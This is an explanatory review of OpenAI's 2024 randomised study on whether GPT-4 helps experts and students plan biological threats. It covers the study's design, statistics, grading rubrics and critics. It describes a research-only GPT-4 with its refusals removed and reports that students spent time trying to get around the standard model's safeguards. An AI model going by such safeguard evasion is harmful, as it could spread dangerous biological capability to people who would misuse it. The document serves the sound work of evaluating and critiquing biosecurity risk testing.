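# OpenAI's 2024 study of whether GPT-4 helps people plan biological threats

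## What the study asked and the terms needed to read it

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* tests whether GPT-4 helps people plan how to make a biological threat. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text that answers questions in prose. OpenAI published the study on 31 January 2024 as part of its Preparedness work, which tests its models for dangerous abilities. It ran the study with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy whose specialists wrote the tasks and graded the answers. Fifty biology experts and fifty students took part. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On average, the people with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate and more complete answers, but none of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number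 of statistical tests it had run. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

Uplift here means how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with existing resources such as the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments of this type, lists some other definitions. RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute associates the word with studies of harmful use. According to the same paper, OpenAI seldom uses the term, and then for differences between versions of a model. In the biological study, however, OpenAI plainly meant a gain in people's scores. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, define a related term, "marginal risk", as the risk an AI system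 adds to the risk from tools already available. An experiment with written tasks measures uplift in scores, and estimating marginal risk from those scores requires further assumptions about what people could do with a better answer.

### Why the internet had to be the comparison

By the middle of 2023, several groups had shown that chatbots could give out dangerous biological information. Policy papers most often cited a demonstration from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) describe how three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, for help causing a pandemic. The researchers concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once someone credibly identifies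 them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

All three groups had chatbots, and no group tried the same task with search engines alone, so the exercise cannot show what the chatbots added. The students could also search the web on their own devices, which makes the chatbots' effect even harder to isolate. Soice and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that the work was a qualitative classroom exercise and not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments (experiments whose plan the researchers file before they collect data), but their conclusion is much stronger than that description allows.

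Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, soon pointed out that the exercise had no group looking for the same information on the internet, and asked for controlled studies of how much uplift models give over the status quo. The blogger 1a3orn, in *Propaganda or Science*, made the complaint more sharply and set two conditions for taking the risk seriously. The model must supply information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, and lack of that information must be a real obstacle to making a weapon. A follow-up paper that 1a3orn also criticised contains a reasonable reply to the first condition, which is that a chatbot can matter without revealing anything new because it can make scattered and difficult material quicker to understand. A controlled comparison can test that too, since if chatbots save people effort, those who have one should produce better answers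 in the same time, even when every fact in the answers is already online. The second condition is harder to test, and OpenAI's experiment did not address it. OpenAI itself said that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat.

OpenAI had already compared GPT-4 with search engines in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Red teamers, people who probe a system for weaknesses as an attacker would, put a set of weapons-related questions to both. They finished their research faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. But the report describes no random assignment and gives no scores, so readers can't tell how much of the time saved was due to the model and how much to the choice of questions or testers. The 2024 experiment also recorded time, on much shorter tasks, and found no saving. The only controlled comparison OpenAI could cite in the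 2024 study was a red-team study that RAND had published earlier that month. Peppin and colleagues call the internet baseline "critical" and credit RAND and OpenAI with adding it. By their count, OpenAI had 100 participants, RAND had 45 and the MIT exercise had between 9 and 12.

### What OpenAI chose to test

A general-purpose model could make biological threats worse by giving more people access to what is already known, or by helping someone invent something new. OpenAI tested only access, citing Sandbrink, among others, for the distinction. Sandbrink argues that language models mainly lower the barriers to misuse, while biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data, could make the worst possible harm more severe. OpenAI reasoned that access was the most immediate risk because current models are best at pulling together existing written information. It also thought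 a model was unlikely to help with new threats before it could speed up learning about known ones. If that is right, a test of access gives the earlier warning. The experiment did not test this assumption, however, and if it is wrong, a model could look harmless on OpenAI's tasks and still help someone invent a new threat.

OpenAI then adopted three design principles: test with human participants, draw out everything the model can do, and measure the result against existing resources.

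The argument for using human participants is that people get more out of a model than a fixed list of questions does, because they rephrase, catch mistakes and follow up. An automated benchmark, which puts set questions to a model and checks its replies against an answer key, is cheaper. OpenAI had to pay, vet, train and supervise its participants, and every run of such a study exposes a new group to dangerous information. OpenAI gave both the expense and the exposure as reasons for limiting the number of participants. People differ a great deal, and a small sample averages those differences out poorly. The participants only wrote answers and did no laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) has since made the same comparison in a real laboratory, with 153 novices.

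A test meant to warn of a risk should draw out the model's full ability so that it does not understate that risk. OpenAI trained participants in how to question a model and gave them time to practise. The experts in the treatment group also got a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous biology questions without refusing. Using this version is a sensible way to estimate what the model could contribute if its safeguards failed, but a poor guide to what a member of the public could have got from the ordinary version. Even so, OpenAI let participants with access to GPT-4 decide whether to use it, and some never did.

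OpenAI let the control group use search engines, online databases, articles and whatever they already knew, to provide a comparison with existing resources. Uplift measured this way is a difference from the control group's results, so it doesn't show how good those results were. OpenAI reported that dangerous material was easier to find online than it had expected. The more people can find without a model, the less a model can improve their answers, so a small uplift may be due as much to what is on the internet as to any weakness in GPT-4.

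### The statistical terms, in a small example

Suppose eight people take a quiz on the history of bridges, marked from 1 to 10. The organiser splits them into two groups of four by drawing names from a hat, which is called random assignment. The control group may use only the internet, while the treatment group may use the internet and a chatbot. If people chose their own group, the keenest chatbot users might all end up together, and they might also be the best at looking things up. With random assignment, any differences between the groups at the start are due to luck.

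The control group scores 3, 4, 5 and 6, a mean of 4.5. The treatment group scores 4, 6, 7 and 7, a mean of 6. The measured uplift is 1.5 points.

Whether a 1.5-point gap is large depends partly on how much scores vary within each group, which the standard deviation measures. The control group's scores are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 points from their mean, and the squares of these distances add up to 5. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of people, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The treatment group's is about 1.4. A gap of 1.5 is large compared with these spreads, but it would be small if scores were typically 5 points from the mean.

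Luck could still explain the gap. If the chatbot made no difference to anybody, which is called the null hypothesis, each person would have scored the same in either group, and the gap would depend only on who was randomly assigned to which group. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four. The treatment group comes out ahead by 1.5 points or more in 9 of them, so the p-value is 9/70, or about 0.13. In general, a p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions were true. OpenAI used t-tests, which calculate the p-value from the means, standard deviations and group sizes instead of counting every possible assignment, but the p-value has the same meaning.

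Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is at or below a threshold, usually 0.05, which they should set before seeing the data. The quiz result's p-value is above that threshold, so the result is not statistically significant.

This test is one-sided because it counts only the draws that put the treatment group ahead. A two-sided test would also count the 9 draws that put it behind by 1.5 points or more, which would double the p-value to about 0.26. OpenAI's tests were one-sided. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide by statisticians and epidemiologists to common misreadings, consider that appropriate when the practical question concerns only one direction, provided the researchers say so. OpenAI wanted to know whether GPT-4 helps, so the choice is defensible. It also makes a positive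 result easier to reach, which matters when interpreting the lack of one.

A false positive is a significant result where there is no real effect. With a threshold of 0.05, about one test in twenty will produce one when the null hypothesis is true, so a study that runs many tests is likely to produce a few. A false negative is a real effect that the test misses, and the bridge quiz result may well be one. With 25 people in each group, the size OpenAI used, the same gap and spread would give a p-value well below 0.001. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and it is very low with four people per group.

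This is why a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. Greenland and colleagues reject that inference, as well as the idea that a non-significant effect must be small. They also warn against taking a p-value of 0.13 to mean a 13 per cent chance that the chatbot has no effect, since the calculation assumes that it has none. They recommend looking at the effect size together with its confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data.

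Lowering the threshold reduces false positives but, for a study of fixed size, increases false negatives. Which error is worse depends on the study's purpose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, arguing that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. OpenAI took nearly the opposite view of risk testing, that missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm. But it lowered its own threshold to account for the number of statistical tests, and this became the most disputed part of the study.

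### What a judge of the study has to settle

The 2026 guidelines treat a fair comparison, a suitable measure, sound statistics and the reach of the findings as separate requirements. Doing well on one does not make up for failing another, so a carefully randomised trial with a badly chosen score still answers the wrong question. These requirements lead to five questions about OpenAI's experiment, roughly in the order the work was done. Was the comparison fair, so that access to GPT-4 was the only difference between the groups apart from luck? Did the scores measure what would matter to someone trying to make a threat, or something easier to mark? Were the statistical tests and the threshold appropriate? How big was the effect, whether or not it passed the threshold? What decision about a model could a result of that size, from these people and these tasks, support?

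## Who took part and what each group was given

OpenAI wanted to know how GPT-4 affects people with different amounts of training in biology, so it recruited 50 experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It then randomly split the experts into a control group and a treatment group of 25 people each, and did the same with the students.

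| Group (25 people each) | Model | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, control | None | In person, at a secure site |
| Experts, treatment | Research-only GPT-4 | In person, at a secure site |
| Students, control | None | Live, without the secure site |
| Students, treatment | Standard GPT-4 | Live, without the secure site |

OpenAI split each cohort separately, so the group with GPT-4 and the group without it had equal numbers of experts. If it had assigned all 100 people from a single pool, the GPT-4 group might have included more experts, and some of their own knowledge would have looked like help from the model. Within each cohort, the two groups differed at the start only by chance, which the p-value accounts for.

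Random assignment can still produce quite uneven groups when each has only 25 people. About half of the students used language models every day. If exactly 25 of the 50 did, random assignment would divide them 15 to 10 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time. For studies with fewer than 500 people, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring expertise and experience with AI beforehand, randomising within blocks of similar people, and reporting how well the groups match. OpenAI asked participants about their background, but its write-up describes no blocking beyond the two cohorts and no check of balance. An imbalance could have raised or lowered the measured uplift.

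Random assignment doesn't support comparisons between the experts and the students, because holding a PhD can't be randomly assigned. The two cohorts differed in age, habits and many other respects, and OpenAI also gave them different models.

### Two versions of GPT-4

The experts used a research-only version of GPT-4, while the students used the standard model. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on average and the students' by 0.25. Because the groups had different models, the experts' larger gain may not mean that GPT-4 helps people more when they already know biology.

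No expert used the standard model and no student used the research-only one, so expertise and model version are confounded, meaning the data cannot separate their effects. If the two versions were equally useful, the experts gained 0.63 points more than the students from the same help. If the research-only version was worth 0.63 points more than the standard one to anybody who used it, experts and students would have gained equally from the same model. If it was worth a full point more, students using it would have gained 1.25 points, which is more than the experts did.

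The two versions of GPT-4 also differed in how they answered, not only in what they refused. OpenAI examined ten answers from each treatment group and the conversations behind them. Research-only GPT-4 wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), gave more statistics, and would cite sources with web addresses, some of which it had made up. A longer list is more likely to include something a grader is looking for. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, calls for developers to state the exact model version and the safeguards active during testing. OpenAI identified the standard model as the equivalent of gpt-4-0613 but described the other only as a version that answers unsafe questions directly.

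OpenAI kept research-only GPT-4 from the students for security reasons. It also said that this version made up for the experts' lack of practice with chatbots. Neither reason explains why no experts got the standard model, which would have been safer to hand out and would have shown how much the version mattered. Adding such a group would have meant recruiting more experts or making the existing groups smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published about six months later, describes a trial that randomly assigned both experts and novices to the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research-only GPT-4o, which separates the effect of expertise from the effect of the model version.

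Even if both cohorts had been given the same model, it would have been hard to show in the 2024 study that one gained more than the other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing for such a difference takes about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise. OpenAI did so, but readers can compare the cohorts' results only if both had the same model.

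The confound does not affect the comparison within each cohort. The 0.88-point uplift estimates how much research-only GPT-4 helped these experts, and the 0.25-point uplift estimates how much the standard model helped these students. OpenAI wanted to measure the most help GPT-4 could give a malicious person, and using the standard model probably made the students' uplift lower than that maximum. The study did not measure uplift for people with little training using a model that never refuses, which is close to the case raised by the MIT classroom exercise.

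### How often the models refused

OpenAI counted refusals in two ways. It searched for typical refusal wording and found it in 30 student conversations, about 10 per cent, and 3 expert conversations, about 1 per cent. It also had GPT-4 classify the participants' responses, and GPT-4 flagged 28 from students and 17 from experts. If "response" means an answer to one of the five tasks, as it does elsewhere in the write-up, each treatment group produced about 125, and GPT-4 flagged roughly 22 per cent of the students' and 14 per cent of the experts'.

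Both counts include technical errors, such as dropped connections, which looked much like refusals in the records. Errors may explain most of the experts' 17, since OpenAI had set up their version to answer without refusing. If all 17 were errors or misclassifications, and the students had as many, only 11 student responses would have involved a real refusal. The search for refusal wording suggests a far wider gap between the cohorts. Students almost certainly got more refusals than experts, but it's unclear whether they got ten times as many or fewer than twice as many.

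The counts also don't measure how much refusals lowered students' scores. A student who was refused might have lost a minute rephrasing the question or given up on the model. Neither check could detect questions that students never asked because they expected a refusal. OpenAI did notice that students spent "a non-trivial amount of time" trying to get around the safeguards, which left less time for the tasks. Refusals therefore probably made the students' uplift smaller than it would have been with an unrestricted model, but by an unknown amount. That reduction belongs in any estimate of what the public version of GPT-4 contributed. Scale Labs, which later ran a trial of novices with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers, reported that refusals did not appear to make a meaningful difference there. That trial used different tasks, so its result doesn't establish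 how much refusals mattered in OpenAI's study.

### Age, training and practice with chatbots

The students' median age was 25, and they were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI therefore declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general or to compare these students with the experts. Even so, its results section notes that GPT-4 brought the students up to the experts' baseline on two of the five tasks. How the students' extra education affected their uplift is unknown. They could probably ask GPT-4 better questions than younger students could, but they could also find more without it.

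Neither cohort included the people OpenAI was worried about. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), points out that researchers cannot recruit malicious actors and have to use students or professionals, whose motives and incentives are different. A person determined to do harm might persist for longer than a paid volunteer with either a search engine or a chatbot, so it is also unknown whether using volunteers raised or lowered the measured uplift.

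All 100 participants, including those in the control groups, were trained to use language models. The trainers suggested asking a model to show its work step by step, support its conclusions with evidence and indicate any uncertainty. They also warned about false statements that sound convincing. The training probably raised measured uplift above what an untrained person would have got from GPT-4. But a serious attacker could learn the same techniques and, with months of practice, could become much better at them than anyone does in one session.

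Very few of the experts used language models every day, and OpenAI worried that this would affect how well people used GPT-4 on the tasks. It found no relationship between earlier use and average accuracy, but had too few people at each level of experience to rule one out. Lack of practice most likely lowered the experts' uplift. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected complete novices to gain little from AI at first, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning to use it. If so, the same model could produce more uplift in a later study because more people had become used to chatbots.

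### Whether people used what they were given

OpenAI let people in the treatment groups choose whether to use GPT-4, and some ignored it while others used nothing else. OpenAI analysed everyone in the group they were assigned to, however much they used GPT-4. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends it as the main analysis. Dropping the people who ignored GPT-4 would have lost the benefit of random assignment, since those people may have been unusually confident or careless.

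This kind of analysis measures the effect of having access to GPT-4, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it. If 5 of the 25 people in a treatment group never open GPT-4, and it adds one point to the score of each of the other 20, the group's average rises by 20/25, or 0.8 points. Dividing that by the share who used it, also 0.8, gives back the one point, provided that access makes no difference to people who don't use it. The guidelines recommend this second estimate as a check, but OpenAI didn't give one. If the aim was to find out how much GPT-4 helps people who use it, making use optional therefore lowered the measured uplift. OpenAI argued that optional use was realistic, since a hostile person might also wrongly dismiss the model.

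OpenAI logged the web pages people opened and the messages they sent to GPT-4. In both cohorts, people with GPT-4 opened fewer web pages per question. The students often seemed to send more messages than the experts, who asked it more detailed questions. GPT-4 evidently replaced some searching, so the uplift is the help people got from the model minus what they would have found on the pages they skipped.

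Members of the control groups could also have used AI secretly, which would have raised their scores and lowered the measured uplift. OpenAI banned them from using any generative AI, including the AI features built into search engines, and threatened to disqualify anyone who did. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a particular problem in studies like this one, because a control group with internet access can easily reach a chatbot. A supervisor in the room watched the experts' screens, but OpenAI describes no such check for the students, so any cheating is more likely to have reduced the students' measured uplift of 0.25 than the experts' 0.88. OpenAI mentions no violations in either cohort.

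Participants also knew whether they had GPT-4. This could have raised or lowered their scores, because people who expect a tool to help may try harder with it, or may trust it too much and check its answers less. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a problem that uplift studies can rarely avoid, since participants can tell when they are using a model.

### Tools, time and working alone

GPT-4 had no access to web browsing or data analysis tools. OpenAI acknowledged that these tools could have made it considerably more useful, so leaving them out probably lowered the measured uplift. Participants could search the web themselves, which would have partly made up for this.

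Each participant had one supervised session of up to five hours. All but 2 of the 100 finished in that time, and the median time was 3.03 hours for the experts and 3.16 for the students. But the limit meant that OpenAI could only set questions that people could answer in a single sitting.

The AI critic Gary Marcus objected that an enterprising group in the real world could take much longer, work together and learn by trial and error. That is a good reason to doubt that the sessions resembled a real plot. But more time would not necessarily have increased uplift, because the control groups would also have had longer to search. It is unknown whether uplift would have risen or fallen. GPT-4 would matter less to someone with months to spare if it mainly saves effort, but a longer project would give it more opportunities to help if it is most useful for working through one problem after another.

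Everyone worked alone, whereas RAND had used small groups, as Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. OpenAI defended its choice by saying that individuals have carried out biological attacks before and can be hard to identify. A team might gain fewer points from GPT-4 because its members already know more between them, but one skilled user might improve the whole team's answers, so it is again unclear whether teams would gain more or less than individuals. The same gain might also matter more for a team. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn better information into practical capability, while lone actors remain limited by their own expertise and ability to carry out a plan.

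### Security and the size of the sample

OpenAI made many of these choices because it worried that the study might itself spread dangerous knowledge. It accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check. Participants signed confidentiality agreements and had training in handling sensitive information and in the risks of dual-use research, which people could use for harm as well as good. The experts worked at a secure site, where staff took their phones. OpenAI said that, for security reasons, it gave the research-only version no tools and allowed access to it only during the experiment.

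Gryphon ran the training and the consent process, but it was not an independent check on OpenAI. Its executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, is one of the study's authors. In a written statement to a US Senate forum, Casagrande (2023) said that Gryphon had been working with language model developers since February 2023, including on controlled experiments.

The same worry led OpenAI to limit the number of participants, since it wanted to be able to repeat the evaluation on later models and expected other developers to run their own. A small sample doesn't bias the estimate of uplift, but it makes the estimate less precise, and OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 people it could detect only very large effects. A small sample also has a security drawback, because researchers may have to repeat an inconclusive study with new participants.

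## How the answers were scored and what the scores measure

Gryphon's specialists wrote five tasks, one for each stage in OpenAI's account of how someone would make a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a news summary of the study, describes these stages as choosing a harmful agent, obtaining it, producing enough of it, preparing it for use and working out how to release it. Every participant attempted all five tasks in a random order, so practice and tiredness did not always affect the same ones.

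OpenAI gave each task a different agent and process so that nobody could combine their answers into a complete route to any one weapon. As a result, participants never had to make their answers fit together, as a real planner would. Total accuracy, a participant's accuracy over all five tasks, therefore measures how well someone answers five separate questions. The study has no data on whether GPT-4 is more or less useful for joining the stages into one plan.

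The study also used only one agent for each stage. If GPT-4 helped more with magnification than with release, the reason could be the stage, or it could be that GPT-4 gives better information about the agent in the magnification task.

OpenAI's study used five tasks on five agents, with one question per stage, which is a very small sample of what a planner might need to know. The results therefore might not generalise, as Walsh wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 2024, though he was wrong to say that OpenAI had used "just one threat scenario". One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about uplift studies in general, saying that finding no uplift on the route studied doesn't rule it out on others.

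An advantage of OpenAI's narrow tasks was that Gryphon could write down in advance what a correct answer contained. RAND, by contrast, let its teams decide how to reach their goal, and Walsh notes that it then needed many experts to assess the plans.

### The five measures

Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. Accuracy measured whether the answer contained all the key steps, with a 10 meaning successful completion of the task. Completeness measured whether it contained the details needed to carry out those steps. Innovation measured whether the participant had devised a new approach, including one that Gryphon had not anticipated. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants to rate its difficulty from 1 to 10.

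Accuracy is the closest of these measures to what OpenAI wanted to know. Completeness is harder to interpret. OpenAI says it covers "tacit" information, which usually means know-how that people have trouble putting into words, but graders can only credit what someone wrote down. Completeness scores also favour people who write more, as people with a chatbot often do.

The innovation score is a poor guide to danger on these tasks, because a participant who chose a proven method would get a low mark for a sound answer. Time is hard to interpret because a participant could finish quickly either by giving up or by finding the answer at once. According to Walsh, OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, which gave them little reason to hurry, so GPT-4 could have saved effort without shortening the session. Participants rating a task's difficulty couldn't know how hard it would have been in the other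 condition, because each did it only once, either with or without GPT-4.

### Who graded the answers

The 100 participants were given five tasks, producing up to 500 answers to grade on three measures. Gryphon worked from a model answer to write a point-by-point rubric for each measure on each task. An expert with a doctorate in virology and more than ten years' experience assessing threats scored the answers. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then checked them with an automated grader. The human graders did not know whether a participant had used GPT-4.

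This procedure is reasonable, and blinding the graders is its most important part. Participants knew which group they were in, so OpenAI could keep only the graders' expectations out of the results. Strict grading doesn't distort the comparison either, because it lowers both groups' scores alike.

However, the blinding may not have been complete. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the Scale Labs trial, found that people with language models wrote answers about 38 words longer and were much more likely to format them as step-by-step lists. An experienced grader could sometimes have guessed from the style who had used a model. It is unclear whether that would have raised or lowered the scores.

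It is also unclear how much the second and third checks added. Confirming a colleague's score is easier than producing one's own, and people who can see an existing score tend to stay close to it. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how many people graded each answer independently, how often they disagreed and how they settled disagreements. Their standard is for benchmarks rather than trials with human participants, but the reasons for it apply equally here. OpenAI reported none of this, nor how well its automated grader agreed with the experts. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, RAND reported early signs that such a grader can match human experts, but said that only a more rigorous study could settle the matter. OpenAI's automated grader came last, after two people, so its errors probably mattered little.

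Outsiders can't inspect the full rubrics because OpenAI published only one task with a few sample criteria and withheld the rest as too dangerous. That decision is hard to object to, but McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing sensitive material to an independent body and publishing that body's statement. OpenAI's write-up contains no such statement.

### When one missing step cancels the next

When OpenAI scored accuracy, participants who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps in the same category of the rubric, even if they got those steps right. OpenAI reasoned that failing a basic step would prevent success at everything that depends on it.

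Suppose the task is to write instructions for a loaf of bread. The rubric has two categories, making the dough and baking it, each with five steps worth one point each. (The real rubrics' categories and points are not public.) Ana and Ben each give nine of the ten steps. Ana leaves out the first dough step, adding yeast, and Ben leaves out the last dough step, shaping the loaf. Cleo knows how to bake a loaf but nothing about dough.

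| | Steps included | Score at one point per step | Score under OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Ben | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cleo | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Ana and Ben know about the same amount, yet Ben's score is nearly double hers, and hers is the same as Cleo's. The rule is defensible because bread without yeast will not rise however well Ana kneads it, and a score of 9 would make her instructions look better than they are. But she may have thought yeast too obvious to mention. If she had forgotten it, she would find out when her first loaf came out flat and look up what went wrong.

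Walsh criticised this rule, writing that someone who made an early error and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right. That slightly overstates the problem, because the penalty applied only within a category, so Ana keeps her five points for baking. He would be right about a task whose rubric had a single category. He also suggested that researchers look at which steps people missed and why, which would be more informative than the total.

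Stopping the points at the first missing step makes scores depend more on luck. For example, a participant might have an 80 per cent chance of including each of the five steps in a category, independently of the others. With one point for every step included, the average score would be 4 and the standard deviation about 0.9. Under the stopping rule, the average falls to about 2.7 and the standard deviation rises to about 2.0.

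If GPT-4 raises the probability for every step to 85 per cent, the average gain is 0.25 points at one point per step and 0.46 points under the stopping rule. But scores are much more spread out under the stopping rule, so the gain is only 0.24 standard deviations, compared with about 0.30 at one point per step. A study using the stopping rule would therefore need over 50 per cent more people to detect the gain equally reliably.

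The stopping rule could have exaggerated GPT-4's help or hidden most of it, depending on which steps people were missing. If GPT-4 raised only the chance of including the first step, from 80 to 95 per cent, the gain would be 0.15 points if every included step earned a point, and 0.50 under the stopping rule. If it did the same for only the last step, the gains would be 0.15 and 0.06. Under the rule, identical answers would still get the same score whichever group they came from.

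According to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*, many teachers in health care believe that students should have to pass every part of an exam, but scores that let a strong part make up for a weak one tend to be more reliable. OpenAI's rule falls between these two approaches. Later biological evaluations have often given partial credit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 participants whose graders used 14 pass/fail indicators weighted by importance. Even with partial credit, the developers warn, one person's submission can shift a group's average substantially. In a group of 25 in OpenAI's study, Ana's four lost points would lower the average for that task by 0.16, which is not negligible compared with the students' overall uplift of 0.25.

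OpenAI could have reported accuracy with and without the rule, which would have shown how much the rule affected the uplift. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o later in 2024, it kept the five stages and again worked with Gryphon on the rubrics, but it published pass rates, in which a near miss counts as a failure.

### Experts who scored little better than students

Soon after publication, some readers noticed that experts with only the internet had scored little better than students with only the internet. OpenAI's own account supports this. GPT-4 brought the students up to the experts' baseline on two tasks, magnification and formulation. The gap between the two groups' baselines on those tasks was probably small, unless the students gained far more there than their average gain of a quarter of a point.

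This casts doubt on the accuracy scale, because if it measures the knowledge someone needs to make a biological threat, people with doctorates and laboratory experience should have a clear lead. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* says that when a test fails to separate experts from novices, either the experts are not really experts or the test is poor. In OpenAI's study, another possible explanation is that the novices were not really novices.

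One explanation is that the tasks mainly rewarded searching. If the steps were all online, a careful student could find them about as well as a biologist could. OpenAI's remark that step-by-step methods were easy to find supports this. If so, the score is still a fair measure of access to information, which is what OpenAI set out to test. But it would be a poor measure of expertise, and so a poor test of whether a chatbot could give an amateur an expert's knowledge. If a doctorate adds only half a point, a chatbot that conveyed exactly what a doctorate teaches would also add only half a point, so we could infer little from a small uplift about how much GPT-4 knows.

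Or the students, who were more educated than OpenAI had expected, may have been unusually able. In that case the scale could be sound, and the missing gap would reflect who was recruited. The students' uplift would also be a poor estimate of the uplift for real beginners.

The groups were also small enough that chance could have hidden a real gap. If the experts were truly one point better and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 2 points, the observed gap with 25 people per group would often be anywhere from zero to two points. In that case the scoring scale would not be at fault, but the uplift estimates come from groups of the same size and would be just as uncertain.

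A doctorate in biology is a broad qualification, and few of the experts can have specialised in all five of the agents and processes. Outside their own field, they may have been doing much the same searching as the students. The experts' uplift would then show how much GPT-4 helps well-trained outsiders, but not how much it helps specialists. The rule about missing steps could also have lowered the experts' scores, if they were more inclined to leave out what seemed obvious.

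Later evidence suggests that the kind of question matters a good deal. Zhang and colleagues report that, without AI, experts scored 0.222 and novices 0.051 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory troubleshooting. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 0.310 and 0.104. Both groups could use the internet, so a search engine does not always make up for a lack of training. The novices had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, though, so the difference between these results and OpenAI's could come from the people as well as the questions. Searchable tasks and able students probably both contributed to OpenAI's 2024 results, but the data can't show how much each did.

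A better check would have been to give the tasks to a few specialists in each agent and to some people with no background in biology, allowing both groups to use only the internet. If the two groups had scored about the same, that would have been strong evidence that the scale doesn't measure expertise. Much higher scores from the specialists would have been reassuring, but wouldn't have proved that it does. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on testing in medicine, gives the example of an exam that is meant to measure suturing but actually measures sterile technique. Senior doctors would still outscore students on it, because they are better at both.

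### From a written answer to a laboratory

The scores measure the information participants wrote down, not whether they could succeed in a laboratory. OpenAI acknowledged this limit and said that the physical work could be a sizeable obstacle, especially for people with only student-level experience.

Graders scored written answers, and no participant carried out any of the stages. An accuracy score of 10 means that a grader found every key step in an answer, but a person could copy all of those steps from a website or a chatbot without being able to perform any of them. OpenAI, however, writes that a 10 in principle indicates "successful execution" of a stage, and it treated 8 as a level of concern.

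A written score can also understate what someone could do in a laboratory. Someone with a mediocre written answer might do well there by trying things and asking for help when they failed, and GPT-4 might be most useful in giving that help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. OpenAI's tasks covered finding information and some of the planning. Measuring physical execution and recovery from failure requires a laboratory trial, such as the one Hong and colleagues later ran.

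## What the scores showed and how they were reported

OpenAI found higher average scores with GPT-4 on accuracy and completeness, and no clear change on the other three measures.

| Measure | Experts with GPT-4, against internet only | Students with GPT-4, against internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1 to 10) | 0.88 points higher | 0.25 points higher |
| Completeness (1 to 10) | 0.82 points higher | 0.41 points higher |
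| Innovation (1 to 10) | No trend, low scores in both groups | No trend, low scores in both groups |
| Time per task | No evidence of a saving | No evidence of a saving |
| Self-rated difficulty (1 to 10) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

None of these differences was statistically significant after the correction for multiple tests.

The accuracy figures are averages over five tasks, so across a whole session an expert with GPT-4 earned about 4.4 more points out of a possible 50, and a student about 1.25 more. OpenAI gives only the differences in average score in its text and shows the scores themselves in bar charts, so the text doesn't show whether the experts' average rose from about 3 to 4 or from about 7 to 8.

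OpenAI used the innovation score to test whether GPT-4 gave people hard-to-find information or combined known information in a new way. It saw no sign of either, though it suggests people may have relied on techniques they knew would work.

Each task took roughly 20 to 30 minutes, with or without GPT-4. Five tasks of that length add up to 100 to 150 minutes, but the median completion time was just over three hours in both cohorts. OpenAI doesn't explain the remaining time, which may have been spent on breaks or training.

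### The pattern across the five tasks

Accuracy rose on almost every task in both cohorts. Marcus counted increases on all five tasks for the experts, and a friend of his with statistical expertise counted increases in nine of the ten comparisons. If both counts are right, the exception was one of the students' tasks.

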